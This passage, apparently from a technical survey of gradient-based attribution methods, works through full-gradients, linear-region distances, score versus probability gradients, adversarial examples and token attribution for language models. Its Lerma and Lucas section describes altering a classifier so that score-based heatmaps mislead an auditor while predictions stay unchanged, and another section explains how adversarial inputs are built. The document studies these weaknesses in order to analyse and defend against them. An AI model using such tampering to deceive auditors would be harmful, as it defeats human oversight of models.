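Srinivas and Fleuret go further and divide the intercept among the biases. Their full-gradient consists of the input gradient and, for each bias, the bias times the slope of the score with respect to it. For the two-unit network at (2, 3), the input gradient is (2, −1) and the bias terms are (−2, 6). These values are constant throughout the region. The score is the dot product of the input gradient and the input, plus the sum of the bias terms.

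They illustrate the idea with a function that levels off:

f(x) = a − ReLU(b − x), with a = 1 and b = 1

The function rises with x until x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns nothing to x, the only input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns x the whole score of 1. The full-gradient method assigns 1 to the constant a and 0 to b, and needs no baseline.

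This arithmetic is correct, but it does not fully explain which part of the input produced the score. The score would have been 0 at x = 0, so the value of x matters, yet the arithmetic attributes the whole score to a constant inside the network.

The division also depends on how the network computes the function. The same function can be written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has no output constant. At x = 2, the full-gradient of this version assigns the score to the bias of the unit ReLU(x − 1). Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different full-gradients, although their input gradients and total intercepts are the same.

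For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret turn the full-gradient into a saliency map called FullGrad. A convolutional layer applies each bias at every position, so the bias terms form small maps. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales these maps, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them to a map of each pixel's slope times its value. Because of the absolute values and the rescaling, the terms no longer sum exactly to the network's output. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the result is approximate and that their own proposition about saliency maps applies to it.

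### How far the nearest boundary is

The gradient is exact only up to the edge of the region, so its usefulness depends on the distance to that edge. The distance to a unit's boundary is the absolute value of its sum divided by the length of that sum's gradient with respect to the input. At (2, 3), the sum in v is 1 and its gradient is (0, 1), so the distance is 1. The sum in u is 4 and its gradient is (1, 1), so the distance is about 2.8. The formula for the score is therefore exact for any step shorter than 1, in any direction.

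Lee and colleagues measured this distance in a network with four hidden layers of 300 units each, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They also trained versions with a penalty that pushes the boundaries away from the training images.

| Training | Accuracy | Regions occupied by 10,000 test images | Median distance to boundary, pixels from 0 to 1 | Same distance in grey levels, 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
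| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.15 |
| With penalty | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 2.3 |
| With stronger penalty | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 7.6 |

With ordinary training, every test image was in its own region, and the nearest boundary was typically a fraction of a grey level away. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one level. But reaching the nearest boundary usually requires changing many pixels at once, so a single pixel can change by more before the image crosses a boundary. For the median image, switching a unit by changing one pixel took a change of at least about 1.4 levels.

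Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by one level moves the image a distance of 28 levels, while the largest distance to a boundary for any test image was about 2.3. Noise this small in every pixel will therefore usually switch some units, even though people can hardly see it.

The penalty increased the median distance about fifteenfold with no loss of accuracy in the reported figures, so small regions are not inevitable. Exact distances required too much computation for a larger network with about 270,000 input values per photograph, so Lee and colleagues instead measured how much the gradient changed near each photograph.

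In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that the average distance to the nearest boundary in several MNIST networks stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, both before and during training. Larger networks therefore tend to have nearer boundaries. For a network with 1,200 hidden neurons, like the one Lee and colleagues used, this gives a range of 0.0003 to 0.0013. Their median of 0.0006 falls in that range if both studies scale pixels the same way.

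### How many regions a path crosses

In theory, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick found far fewer in practice. A line through the origin and a training image crossed about as many regions as the network had neurons.

That can still be a large number. Gamba and colleagues counted regions in an eight-layer network for small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They shifted each photograph by four pixels in different directions and connected the shifted copies with straight lines to form a loop. A loop crossed about 78,000 regions on average, even though all the copies show the same object.

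The number of regions also depends on the network's design. Qi and colleagues counted regions exactly for small networks with two inputs and one hidden layer. On one dataset, networks with 128 hidden units had an average of 6,552 regions in a window around the data when trained with batch normalisation, compared with 2,238 without it. Exact counting is infeasible for inputs with as many dimensions as photographs.

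A gradient can still be useful across a boundary, because neighbouring regions can have nearly the same slopes. Gamba and colleagues compared the number of regions along each loop with how far the class scores departed from straight lines between the shifted copies. The two were only weakly related, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27. As they widened another network, the number of regions kept growing, but the departure from straight lines rose and then fell.

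According to these measurements, the gradient gives the exact change in the output of an ordinarily trained network only for very small steps. For larger steps it is an estimate, and neither the distance to the boundary nor the number of regions shows how good that estimate is.

### Language models as linear maps

Most current language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so they have no linear regions of this kind. But *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that a set of matrices can reproduce a model's output for a given text almost exactly. The models tested include versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with up to 70 billion parameters.

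A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector called an embedding. Golden computes one matrix per token. Multiplying each embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the vector from which the model predicts the next token, with a relative error of about one part in a million at standard numerical precision and one in a thousand at half precision.

To get these matrices, Golden runs the model normally but treats parts of the calculation as constants when differentiating.

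| Operation | Held fixed | Still treated as variable |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which rescales a vector | the divisor | the vector it divides |
| Gated activation, which multiplies two quantities | the nonlinear factor | the linear factor |
| Attention, which combines information from different tokens | the weight on each token | the vectors it combines |

With these parts fixed, the remaining operations are linear. Many of the models also have no biases, so there is no intercept.

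The resulting matrix is not the ordinary gradient, because the parts held fixed also depend on the input. The activation function Swish, which some of these models use, shows the difference. It multiplies a number z by sigmoid(z), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z)

At z = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Holding the sigmoid fixed gives a slope of 0.881. The ordinary derivative is 1.091, because it also includes the rise in the sigmoid as z grows.

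| Method | Slope at z = 2 | Slope times 2 | Predicted rise from z = 2 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid held fixed | 0.881 | 1.762 | 0.088 |
| Ordinary derivative | 1.091 | 2.182 | 0.109 |
| True value | – | 1.762 | 0.109 |

ReLU(z) equals z times a switch that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Holding the switch fixed gives a slope that reproduces the output when multiplied by z, while the ordinary derivative gives the slope that predicts how the output changes. For ReLU, these slopes are the same because the switch is constant within a region. In a bias-free ReLU network, the gradient at a given input therefore reproduces the score when multiplied by that input, and also predicts how the score responds to small changes in it.

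Normalisation makes the difference more extreme. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its root mean square gives about (0.85, 1.13), and doubling the vector first gives the same result. The ordinary derivative is correctly zero in this direction, but with the divisor held fixed, doubling the input would appear to double the output. Holding attention weights fixed leaves out any effect that changing one token has by shifting attention towards or away from other tokens.

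Exact reproduction also does not determine a unique matrix. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), holding x₁ fixed assigns the whole score to x₂, and holding x₂ fixed assigns it all to x₁, but both reproduce the score. Llama's gated activations require a similar choice because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Golden holds one of them fixed, but holding the other fixed, along with the sigmoid, would also give an exact linear map, with different entries.

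Golden says that the matrices are nearly exact only for the text they were computed on and will be very different for nearby inputs. "Locally linear" is therefore a weaker claim here than in a ReLU network, where one linear function holds throughout a region. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) states that such matrices cannot describe how sensitive a model is to perturbations, and uses the full derivatives instead.

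The matrices can still help researchers study what a model computes. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that a few directions in each matrix account for most of its effect, and that many of these directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". This is evidence about how the model builds its output for that text, but not about what the model would do if a word changed.

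*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state of a language model makes more likely. The lens replaces all later layers with a matrix of derivatives, averaged over many prompts and positions in the text, and multiplies this matrix by the whole internal state rather than by a small change to it. Even without the averaging, this product would omit the intercept, so the lens can indicate which words a state makes more likely but does not reproduce the model's output exactly.

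## Whether to differentiate the class score or the class probability

To compute an input gradient for a class, one can differentiate the class score, the probability that the softmax computes from all the scores, or the logarithm of that probability. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the score has the advantage of describing exactly how the score changes within a linear region. But the prediction depends only on the differences between scores, so a pixel can strongly affect the cat score without affecting whether the network predicts "cat".

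### Why Simonyan and colleagues used scores

Simonyan and colleagues preferred class scores to class probabilities because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They gave this reason for a different technique from the saliency map. This technique generated a picture to represent each class by starting from a blank image and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the class score. When they raised the probability instead, the pictures were less clear.

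Differentiating the class score makes sense if the aim is to generate an image of a typical goose, because the goose probability can also be raised by lowering the scores of other classes. But if someone wants to know why a network classified a photograph as a goose and not a swan, features that lower the swan score are part of the answer.

### Adding the same function to every score

Adding the same number t to every score multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(t), which then cancels. The number can differ from input to input, so we can add any function g(x) to all the scores without changing the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this changes the score gradient from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g, which can be almost anything because g is arbitrary.

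Suppose a network's cat score is x₁ and its dog score is x₂, and someone adds 5x₂ − x₁ to both. At the input (2, 1), the two versions compare as follows.

| | Original | With 5x₂ − x₁ added |
|---|---|---|
| Cat score | x₁ = 2 | 5x₂ = 5 |
| Dog score | x₂ = 1 | 6x₂ − x₁ = 4 |
| Gradient of cat score | (1, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of dog score | (0, 1) | (−1, 6) |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.73 | 0.73 |

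The cat score exceeds the dog score by x₁ − x₂ in both versions, so the two versions give the same probabilities for every input. But the saliency map for "cat" highlights only x₁ in the original and only x₂ in the altered version.

Both gradients correctly measure the sensitivity of the cat score. In the altered version, raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the cat score by 0.5, but it also raises the dog score by 0.6, so the probability of "cat" falls from 0.73 to 0.71. The original gradient is incomplete too, because it is zero for x₂, although x₂ affects the prediction as much as x₁ does.

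*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks this property numerically by comparing a random ten-class classifier with 100 equivalent versions, which combine such shifts with matching changes to the hidden values. The probabilities differ by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

### The gradient of the log probability

The logarithm of a class probability is

log p_c = S_c − log[exp(S_1) + … + exp(S_K)]

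Differentiating the last term gives each class's gradient multiplied by exp(S_k) and divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is the same as multiplying it by p_k. The result is

∇log p_c = ∇S_c − (p_1∇S_1 + … + p_K∇S_K)

The gradient of a class's log-probability is the gradient of that class's score minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' score gradients. Adding g to every score adds ∇g to both terms, because the probabilities sum to 1, so it cancels. In the example, the original network gives (1, 0) − (0.73, 0.27) = (0.27, −0.27), and the altered one gives (0, 5) − (−0.27, 5.27), which is also (0.27, −0.27).

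The gradient of the class probability p_c equals p_c times the gradient of log p_c. For any one image, the two gradient maps therefore differ only in overall brightness.

In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally favour differentiating after the softmax, partly because this matches how networks learn. The usual training loss for an image of class c is −log p_c, so its gradient is the negative of the log-probability gradient. The gradient of one class score captures only part of a pixel's effect on the loss.

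The log-probability gradient is unaffected only by changes that leave the probabilities exactly the same. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, rapid ripple to the loss can greatly change its gradient. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

### Why this class and not the others

The log-probability gradient can also be written as a sum over the other classes:

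∇log p_c = sum over k ≠ c of p_k(∇S_c − ∇S_k)

Each term compares the predicted class with one rival, and more probable rivals get more weight. Suppose a network with three classes, dog, wolf and boat, gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 for each of two photographs. It gives "wolf" 0.39 and "boat" 0.01 for the first photograph, and the reverse for the second.

| Feature | Slope of dog score | Slope of wolf score | Slope of boat score | Slope of log p(dog), wolf likelier | Slope of log p(dog), boat likelier |
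|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Collar | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.41 |

The dog score is most sensitive to fur in both photographs. But more fur barely helps to distinguish a dog from a wolf, so the log probability of "dog" hardly changes with fur when "wolf" is the main alternative.

Wang and Wang argue in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022) that people who ask why a model chose a class usually mean why it chose that class and not the others. They propose taking the gradient of the class's score and subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' score gradients, where the weights are those classes' probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The result equals the log-probability gradient divided by 1 − p_c. It is also the gradient of the log odds of the class against all the others combined, and statisticians measure weight of evidence on the log-odds scale. But it is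 still a slope, so it does not measure how much evidence the image already contains.

To test the idea, Wang and Wang used nine networks and changed the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet photographs slightly in the directions of different gradients. The weighted contrast raised the probability of the target class and the accuracy the most. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, confirmed the pattern and found that the plain score gradient mainly raised the score. They add that the weighted contrast's effect on the probability is unsurprising, since a gradient of the probability should be good at raising it.

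A second experiment used Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer of an image network. The layer has many channels, each a small map of where a visual feature occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel, multiplies the channel by that average and adds up the results. It normally then drops negative values, but these experiments kept them as evidence against the class.

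Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment on bird photographs for which the network gave the second most likely species a probability above 0.1. They blurred parts of each photograph and measured the second species' share of the combined probability of the top two. This share was 0.288 before blurring.

| Regions left unblurred | Heatmap from the score | Heatmap from the probability |
|---|---|---|
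| For the second choice | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Against the second choice | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the regions that count against a species should lower its share, but its share rose when the regions came from the score heatmap. The score heatmaps were much the same for both species, so they did little to distinguish them. When one species dominated, the choice of output mattered much less. In that case, keeping only the regions in favour of the top species left its share at 0.981 with the score and 0.979 with the probability.

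Wang and Wang conclude that scores are better for locating objects and probabilities for distinguishing classes. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for the claim about location. Yang and colleagues trained networks to predict a chosen class whenever a planted pattern appeared in the image. Among gradient-based methods, maps made from scores located the pattern better than maps made from probabilities. But when they replaced the highlighted pixels with clean ones to undo the false prediction, neither kind of map was consistently better across the three datasets.

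### Images the network is almost certain about

The gradient of a probability can vanish where the class is clearest, as Baehrens and colleagues found at the centre of a cluster. The log-probability gradient has the same drawback, because it contains the factor 1 − p_c. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives the example of an axolotl that a network recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The Grad-CAM heatmap computed from the score highlighted the animal, but the one computed from the probability did not. The probability worked better for a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, where the score heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog and the probability heatmap did not.

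Cai prevents the gradient from vanishing by differentiating the sum of the score and the log probability. But this brings back the original problem, because adding g to every score again changes the result by ∇g. The log odds avoid both problems, because their gradient lacks the factor 1 − p_c and does not change when g is added to every score. Calculating the log odds directly from the scores avoids rounding errors, since a computer may round a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1.

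### A heatmap that moves to the corner

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) added the same quantity to every class score of VGG19, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. The quantity was 10 times the sum of all channels at the upper left position of a late layer. Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the scores then moved to the upper left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. The predictions and the heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change.

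The heatmaps' move to the corner is surprising because standard Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions. The added term should raise every channel's weight equally and brighten the areas where the channels are most active overall. A variant that multiplies gradients and channel values position by position would highlight the corner. With either method, the heatmap computed from the class score can change while the predictions stay the same.

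Anyone with access to a model repository could make the alteration without retraining the model, and checking the model's predictions would not reveal it. An auditor who relied on score heatmaps could be misled about any image.

### An implicit model of the inputs

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". This raises the question of why the score gradients of ordinary networks look so sensible. Their proposed answer is that the scores also describe how the inputs of each class are distributed. They define a joint probability density for an input x and a class c:

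p(x, c) = exp(S_c(x)) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this density recovers the softmax, so every softmax classifier contains such an implicit density model. If all classes are equally common, the score gradient equals the gradient of log p(x | c), so it shows which small changes would make the input more typical of the class, whether or not they help distinguish it from other classes.

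The score gradient also splits into two parts:

∇S_c = ∇log p(c | x) + ∇log p(x)

One part of the class score's gradient concerns the choice of class, and the other concerns how common such inputs are in the implicit model. For the original cat score, these parts are (0.27, −0.27) and (0.73, 0.27). Adding the function changes only the second part, which becomes (−0.27, 5.27).

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that score gradients look sensible when the implicit model resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used score matching to vary the resemblance. Here "score" means the gradient of a log density, not a class score. The method trains a model's gradient to match that of the data, and it does not require Z. Their version encourages the network to give real images a higher class score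 than slightly noisy copies, and to keep the gradient small. They also trained one network that was encouraged to score the noisy copies higher, and another with only a penalty on gradient size.

The implicit models were judged on images generated by starting from random inputs and raising a class score. The test was whether a separate classifier recognised the intended class in these images.

| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognised |
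|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reversed | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern, looking clearest for the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty and noisiest for the reversed one. Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients with the average pixel value and measured how much accuracy remained. The same two networks retained the most accuracy, and the reversed one retained the least.

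Those two networks might have tolerated the damage better, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test using all four sets of gradients to choose pixels for the ordinary network. The gradients of those two networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This suggests that the clearer gradients contain useful information about the images, but it is also a reason to doubt that a gradient explains how a particular network works.

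The experiments show that changing the implicit model can make gradients clearer or noisier, but they are weaker evidence that the implicit model explains the gradients of ordinary networks. The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so its implicit model was poor in at least this respect. The gradient penalty worked well without explicitly training the density model, so smoothness may be what matters. The results also depended on the settings. One score-matched network had an accuracy of about 71 per cent, and the separate classifier recognised 41 per cent of the images it produced. Another had an accuracy of about 72 per cent, and the classifier recognised 73 per cent of its images. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that they do not know why ordinary training would produce a realistic implicit model.

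### Whether ordinary training uses the freedom

One objection to the shift argument is that nobody adds 5x₂ − x₁ to the scores of a real network. Lerma and Lucas suggest that two training runs could nevertheless produce networks with the same predictions and very different score gradients. But they show in their demonstration paper that adding the same function to every score does not change the training loss. Training therefore would not remove such a function, but the loss would not favor creating one either.

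The derivative of the loss with respect to a class score is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. These derivatives sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a feature's last-layer weights across the classes. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives this as a case of a general rule that links symmetries to conserved quantities, and *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that a softmax classification layer has exactly one such conserved sum per feature.

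Training therefore leaves the last-layer weights of the average class score unchanged. If each class's weights started as independent random numbers centred on zero, their average over 1,000 classes is typically about one thirty-second of the size of a single starting weight. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all weights, makes this average smaller still.

If the average score were exactly constant, the probabilities would fully determine the score gradients:

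S_c = log p_c − (average of log p_k over all classes) + constant

Subtracting the average score from both versions of the cat score gives the same gradient, (0.5, −0.5). The score gradient of an ordinarily trained network is therefore approximately a contrast between one class and the unweighted average of all classes, which makes it far from arbitrary.

This is consistent with a result from Wang and Wang, who used a network that classifies 200 bird species. From each species' score heatmap, they subtracted the average heatmap of the other species, and the heatmaps barely changed. If all the scores shared a large function, the subtraction would have removed it and visibly changed the heatmaps.

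The reply is convincing for networks trained in the ordinary way, but it has exceptions. Optimisers that scale the step for each weight separately, such as Adam, may not preserve the sums. Penalties on the class scores or their gradients, like those of Srinivas and Fleuret, can also change the shared function. Someone who doesn't know how a network was made can compute the gradient of the average score with one extra backward pass and subtract it from the gradient of the class score. If the map changes noticeably, the scores share a function that the predictions do not depend on.

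Even without such a function, the score gradient gives every other class the same weight. In a network with 1,000 classes, it compares "dog" with an average of classes that mostly lack fur. Fur can therefore remain bright in the saliency map even when the only plausible alternative is "wolf".

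## What a small change means for pixels and for words

Whichever output we differentiate, the gradient describes how it responds to tiny changes in the input, and many of these changes lead to inputs that never occur in practice. For an image, a tiny change usually adds a faint speckle that no camera would record. For text, it turns a word's vector into one that belongs to no word.

### Thirty thousand tiny changes

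Suppose a score is linear in the 30,000 numbers of a small colour picture, and each slope is either 0.001 or −0.001 per grey level. Changing one number by one level shifts the score by 0.001, and changing it from 0 to 255 shifts the score by only 0.255. But if we raise every number with a positive slope by one level and lower all the others by one level, the score rises by 30. If we instead choose the direction of each change at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.17.

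Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why slightly altered inputs can make a network fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named them adversarial examples. On handwritten digits with pixels from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel made a network misclassify every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly.

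Goodfellow and colleagues change every input value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the training error's derivative with respect to that value. For one photograph, a change of one grey level altered the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier. For a linear classifier they trained to tell 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The pattern they added was the signs of the classifier's weights, which a person would not readily connect with 3s or 7s.

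The gradient correctly reflects these failures, because the score is that sensitive to the combined change. But in the example with 30,000 numbers, the saliency map is equally bright everywhere, and each pixel provides at most a tiny part of the evidence. A network can be extremely sensitive to a pattern spread over the whole image even when no single pixel accounts for the prediction.

The linear explanation assumed that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line between them crosses many regions, usually more than a line in a random direction does. The assumption is therefore wrong, but the arithmetic can still hold because slopes can stay similar from one region to the next.

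### Predictive patterns and blind spots

A small change that flips the class may still involve real evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data that are highly predictive but brittle and impossible for people to interpret. If they are right, a large gradient can come from a pattern that is strong evidence for the class, even if the saliency map looks like noise.

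Other adversarial examples seem to use no such pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in a particular set of trained weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) see no consensus on the cause but favour superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

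A saliency map alone doesn't show whether a bright area belongs to a predictive pattern or to a blind spot. Testing the altered image on separately trained networks helps, since they should rarely misclassify an image that exploits a blind spot in one network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fairly large share of their examples were also misclassified by networks trained on entirely different images of digits, which favours shared patterns over quirks of individual networks.

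### Changes along and across the set of natural images

Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often picture them as a thin, curved surface called the data manifold. Changing an image in some directions, such as by making a pen stroke slightly thicker, moves it along the surface and keeps it natural. Other directions lead off the surface, to images that no longer look natural.

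Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how much larger the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class is than the set of natural images of that class. In the small photographs they used, of 3,072 numbers each, natural images of one class vary in about 10 dimensions by one measure and about 20 by another. To find images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the class's probability passed 0.9. These images vary in about 3,060 dimensions by the first measure and at least 500 by the second. Starting from random noise accounts for some of this spread, but the network still classified every one of them with high confidence.

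Training does little to control the score's slope in directions that leave the data manifold. Suppose x₂ is zero in every training example and the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The derivative of the training error with respect to w₂ is proportional to x₂, so w₂ never moves from its random starting value. If w₁ ends at 1 and w₂ started at 5, the gradient is (1, 5), and its largest entry is for an input that never varies in the training data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) similarly proves that training a two-layer network on data confined to a flat subspace leaves a large gradient at right angles to that subspace, and that the gradient is larger when the data occupy fewer dimensions.

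In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a trained network's gradient runs along the manifold. To know the manifold exactly, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They used it to generate each 1,024-pixel digit from ten numbers, so at each digit 10 directions ran along the manifold and 1,014 ran across it. They then trained a classifier to over 99 per cent accuracy and divided the length of its gradient's component along the manifold by the length of the whole gradient.

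| Vector | Fraction of its length along the manifold |
|---|---|
| Random direction | about 0.10 |
| Gradient, ordinary training | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, ordinary training | 0.40 |
| Gradient, training on adversarial examples | 0.68 |

Lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so a fraction of 0.31 means that roughly 90 per cent of the squared length runs across the manifold. That share is large mainly because many more directions run across the manifold than along it, but a typical slope along it is about three times as steep as a typical slope across it.

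The two components also looked different. For an image of a 3, the component along the manifold was negative where extra ink would complete an 8, while the component across it consisted of scattered spots. In 600 comparisons, people chose the component along the manifold as more structured 580 times and never chose the other. But Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random vector along the manifold looks structured, so this does not make the component a better explanation. They also prove that a classifier can make no mistakes and still have gradients that run entirely across the manifold for about half of its inputs.

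In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) found that an ordinary network given small photographs reacted more to random changes across the manifold than along it. Training for robustness reversed this. They argue that a network needs sensitivity along the manifold to distinguish the classes, but can lose sensitivity across it with little harm. When they trained for still more robustness, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

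Bordt and colleagues conclude that an explanation should lie along the manifold, and that anything unrelated to the data explains nothing, even if it strongly affects the model. This view suits someone who wants to know how the prediction would change from one natural image to another. But an engineer worried about sensor noise or deliberate tampering needs the component across the manifold, and removing it would hide the network's weakness. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues found in *How to track your tangent space* (2026) that the words researchers read from a language model's internal states with the Jacobian lens depend substantially on the off-manifold part of the derivatives.

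### No word lies between two words

A word has no smallest step comparable to changing a pixel by one grey level, because the points between two tokens' vectors don't correspond to any text. We can still take the gradient with respect to a token's vector and reduce it to one number by taking its length, taking its dot product with the token's vector, or using it to estimate the effect of swapping in another token.

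Take the two-word text "fine ending", with vector u for "fine" and vector v for "ending", and a model that scores how positive the text is:

S = ReLU(u₁ + 2u₂) + ReLU(4v₁ + v₂ + 1)

| | "fine" | "ending" |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (1, 2) | (0.5, −2) |
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Length of gradient | 2.24 | 4.12 |
| Gradient times vector | 5 | 0 |

The score is 5 + 1 = 6. Replacing the vector for "ending" with zeros leaves the score at 6, even though "ending" matters more when measured by gradient length. Its gradient is long because a different word in that position could change the score.

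Hechtlinger found a real example in a film review containing the phrase "ape was outstanding", where "ape" had the longest gradient in the sentence. Hechtlinger attributes this to the two words after it. The network's design supports this explanation. The network processes three words at a time and keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so the gradient for "ape" consists of the weights that the selected filters apply to the first word of a phrase. Any other word in that position would have the same gradient, as long as the network still selected the same phrases.

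Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector avoids this problem. The product is a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the vector became zero. In the example, the estimate is exact, with 5 for "fine" and 0 for "ending". But a vector of zeros usually doesn't correspond to any word either.

A swap estimate compares real words. If e is the current word's vector, e′ the new word's vector and g the gradient, the estimated change in the score is

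g · (e′ − e)

One backward pass gives this estimate for every replacement at every position, because only e′ differs between replacements. Four swaps in the example show how accurate the estimate is.

| Swap | New vector | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" to "good" | (1.2, 2.1) | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| "fine" to "awful" | (−1, −2) | −10 | −5 |
| "ending" to "finale" | (0.6, −2.1) | +0.3 | +0.3 |
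| "ending" to "mess" | (−1, −1) | −5 | −1 |

The estimates are exact for the near-synonyms but much too large for "awful" and "mess", because a ReLU switches off between the old vector and the new one. Swaps that change a text's meaning are usually the interesting ones, and they also tend to move the vector the farthest.

Another advantage of the swap estimate is that it doesn't depend on how the model stores its words. Suppose we multiply the first entry of every word's vector by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10. The model gives the same scores, but the gradient lengths become 2.00 for "fine" and 1.08 for "ending", which reverses their order. If we instead add 3 to the second entry of every vector and subtract it inside the model, the products change from 5 and 0 to 11 and 3. The swap estimates stay the same in both cases.

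### Deleting and masking tokens

Several studies from 2026 check token scores by removing tokens and measuring the effect. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masks tokens in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct according to their rank and reports the gap between two masking conditions. For the plain gradient, the gap was 10.80 points on factual questions, 0.06 on film reviews and −3.27 on reading comprehension. The gradient's ranking therefore seems somewhat useful for the factual questions and of little or no use for the other two tasks.

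Methods that use more than the gradient at one point can do better. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives and reports the best results on five measures based on deleting or inserting tokens. But the method also adds two other components, so the second derivatives may not explain all of the improvement.

The results also depend on how a study removes tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares gradient times vector with other scores on six language models, and warns that masking a token can give different results from replacing it. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), the proposed method came second in deletion tests with Llama and third with Mistral, but did slightly worse in insertion tests. Such tests use only the order of the scores, so small differences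 between words with nearly equal scores can affect the outcome. They don't show whether any individual estimate has the right size.

### Attribution patching

Research on the inner workings of language models compares estimated and real effects more directly. Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal components produce a behaviour. They run the model on two prompts, such as one asking which country Barcelona is in and one asking the same about Beijing. Then they rerun the Barcelona prompt, but replace one component's activation (the numbers it produces) with its activation from the Beijing prompt. The component's effect is the resulting change in the log probability of "Spain".

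Each replacement takes a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion possible neuron replacements for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The formula is the same as for a word swap, with activations instead of word vectors:

estimated effect = gradient · (activation from the other prompt − current activation)

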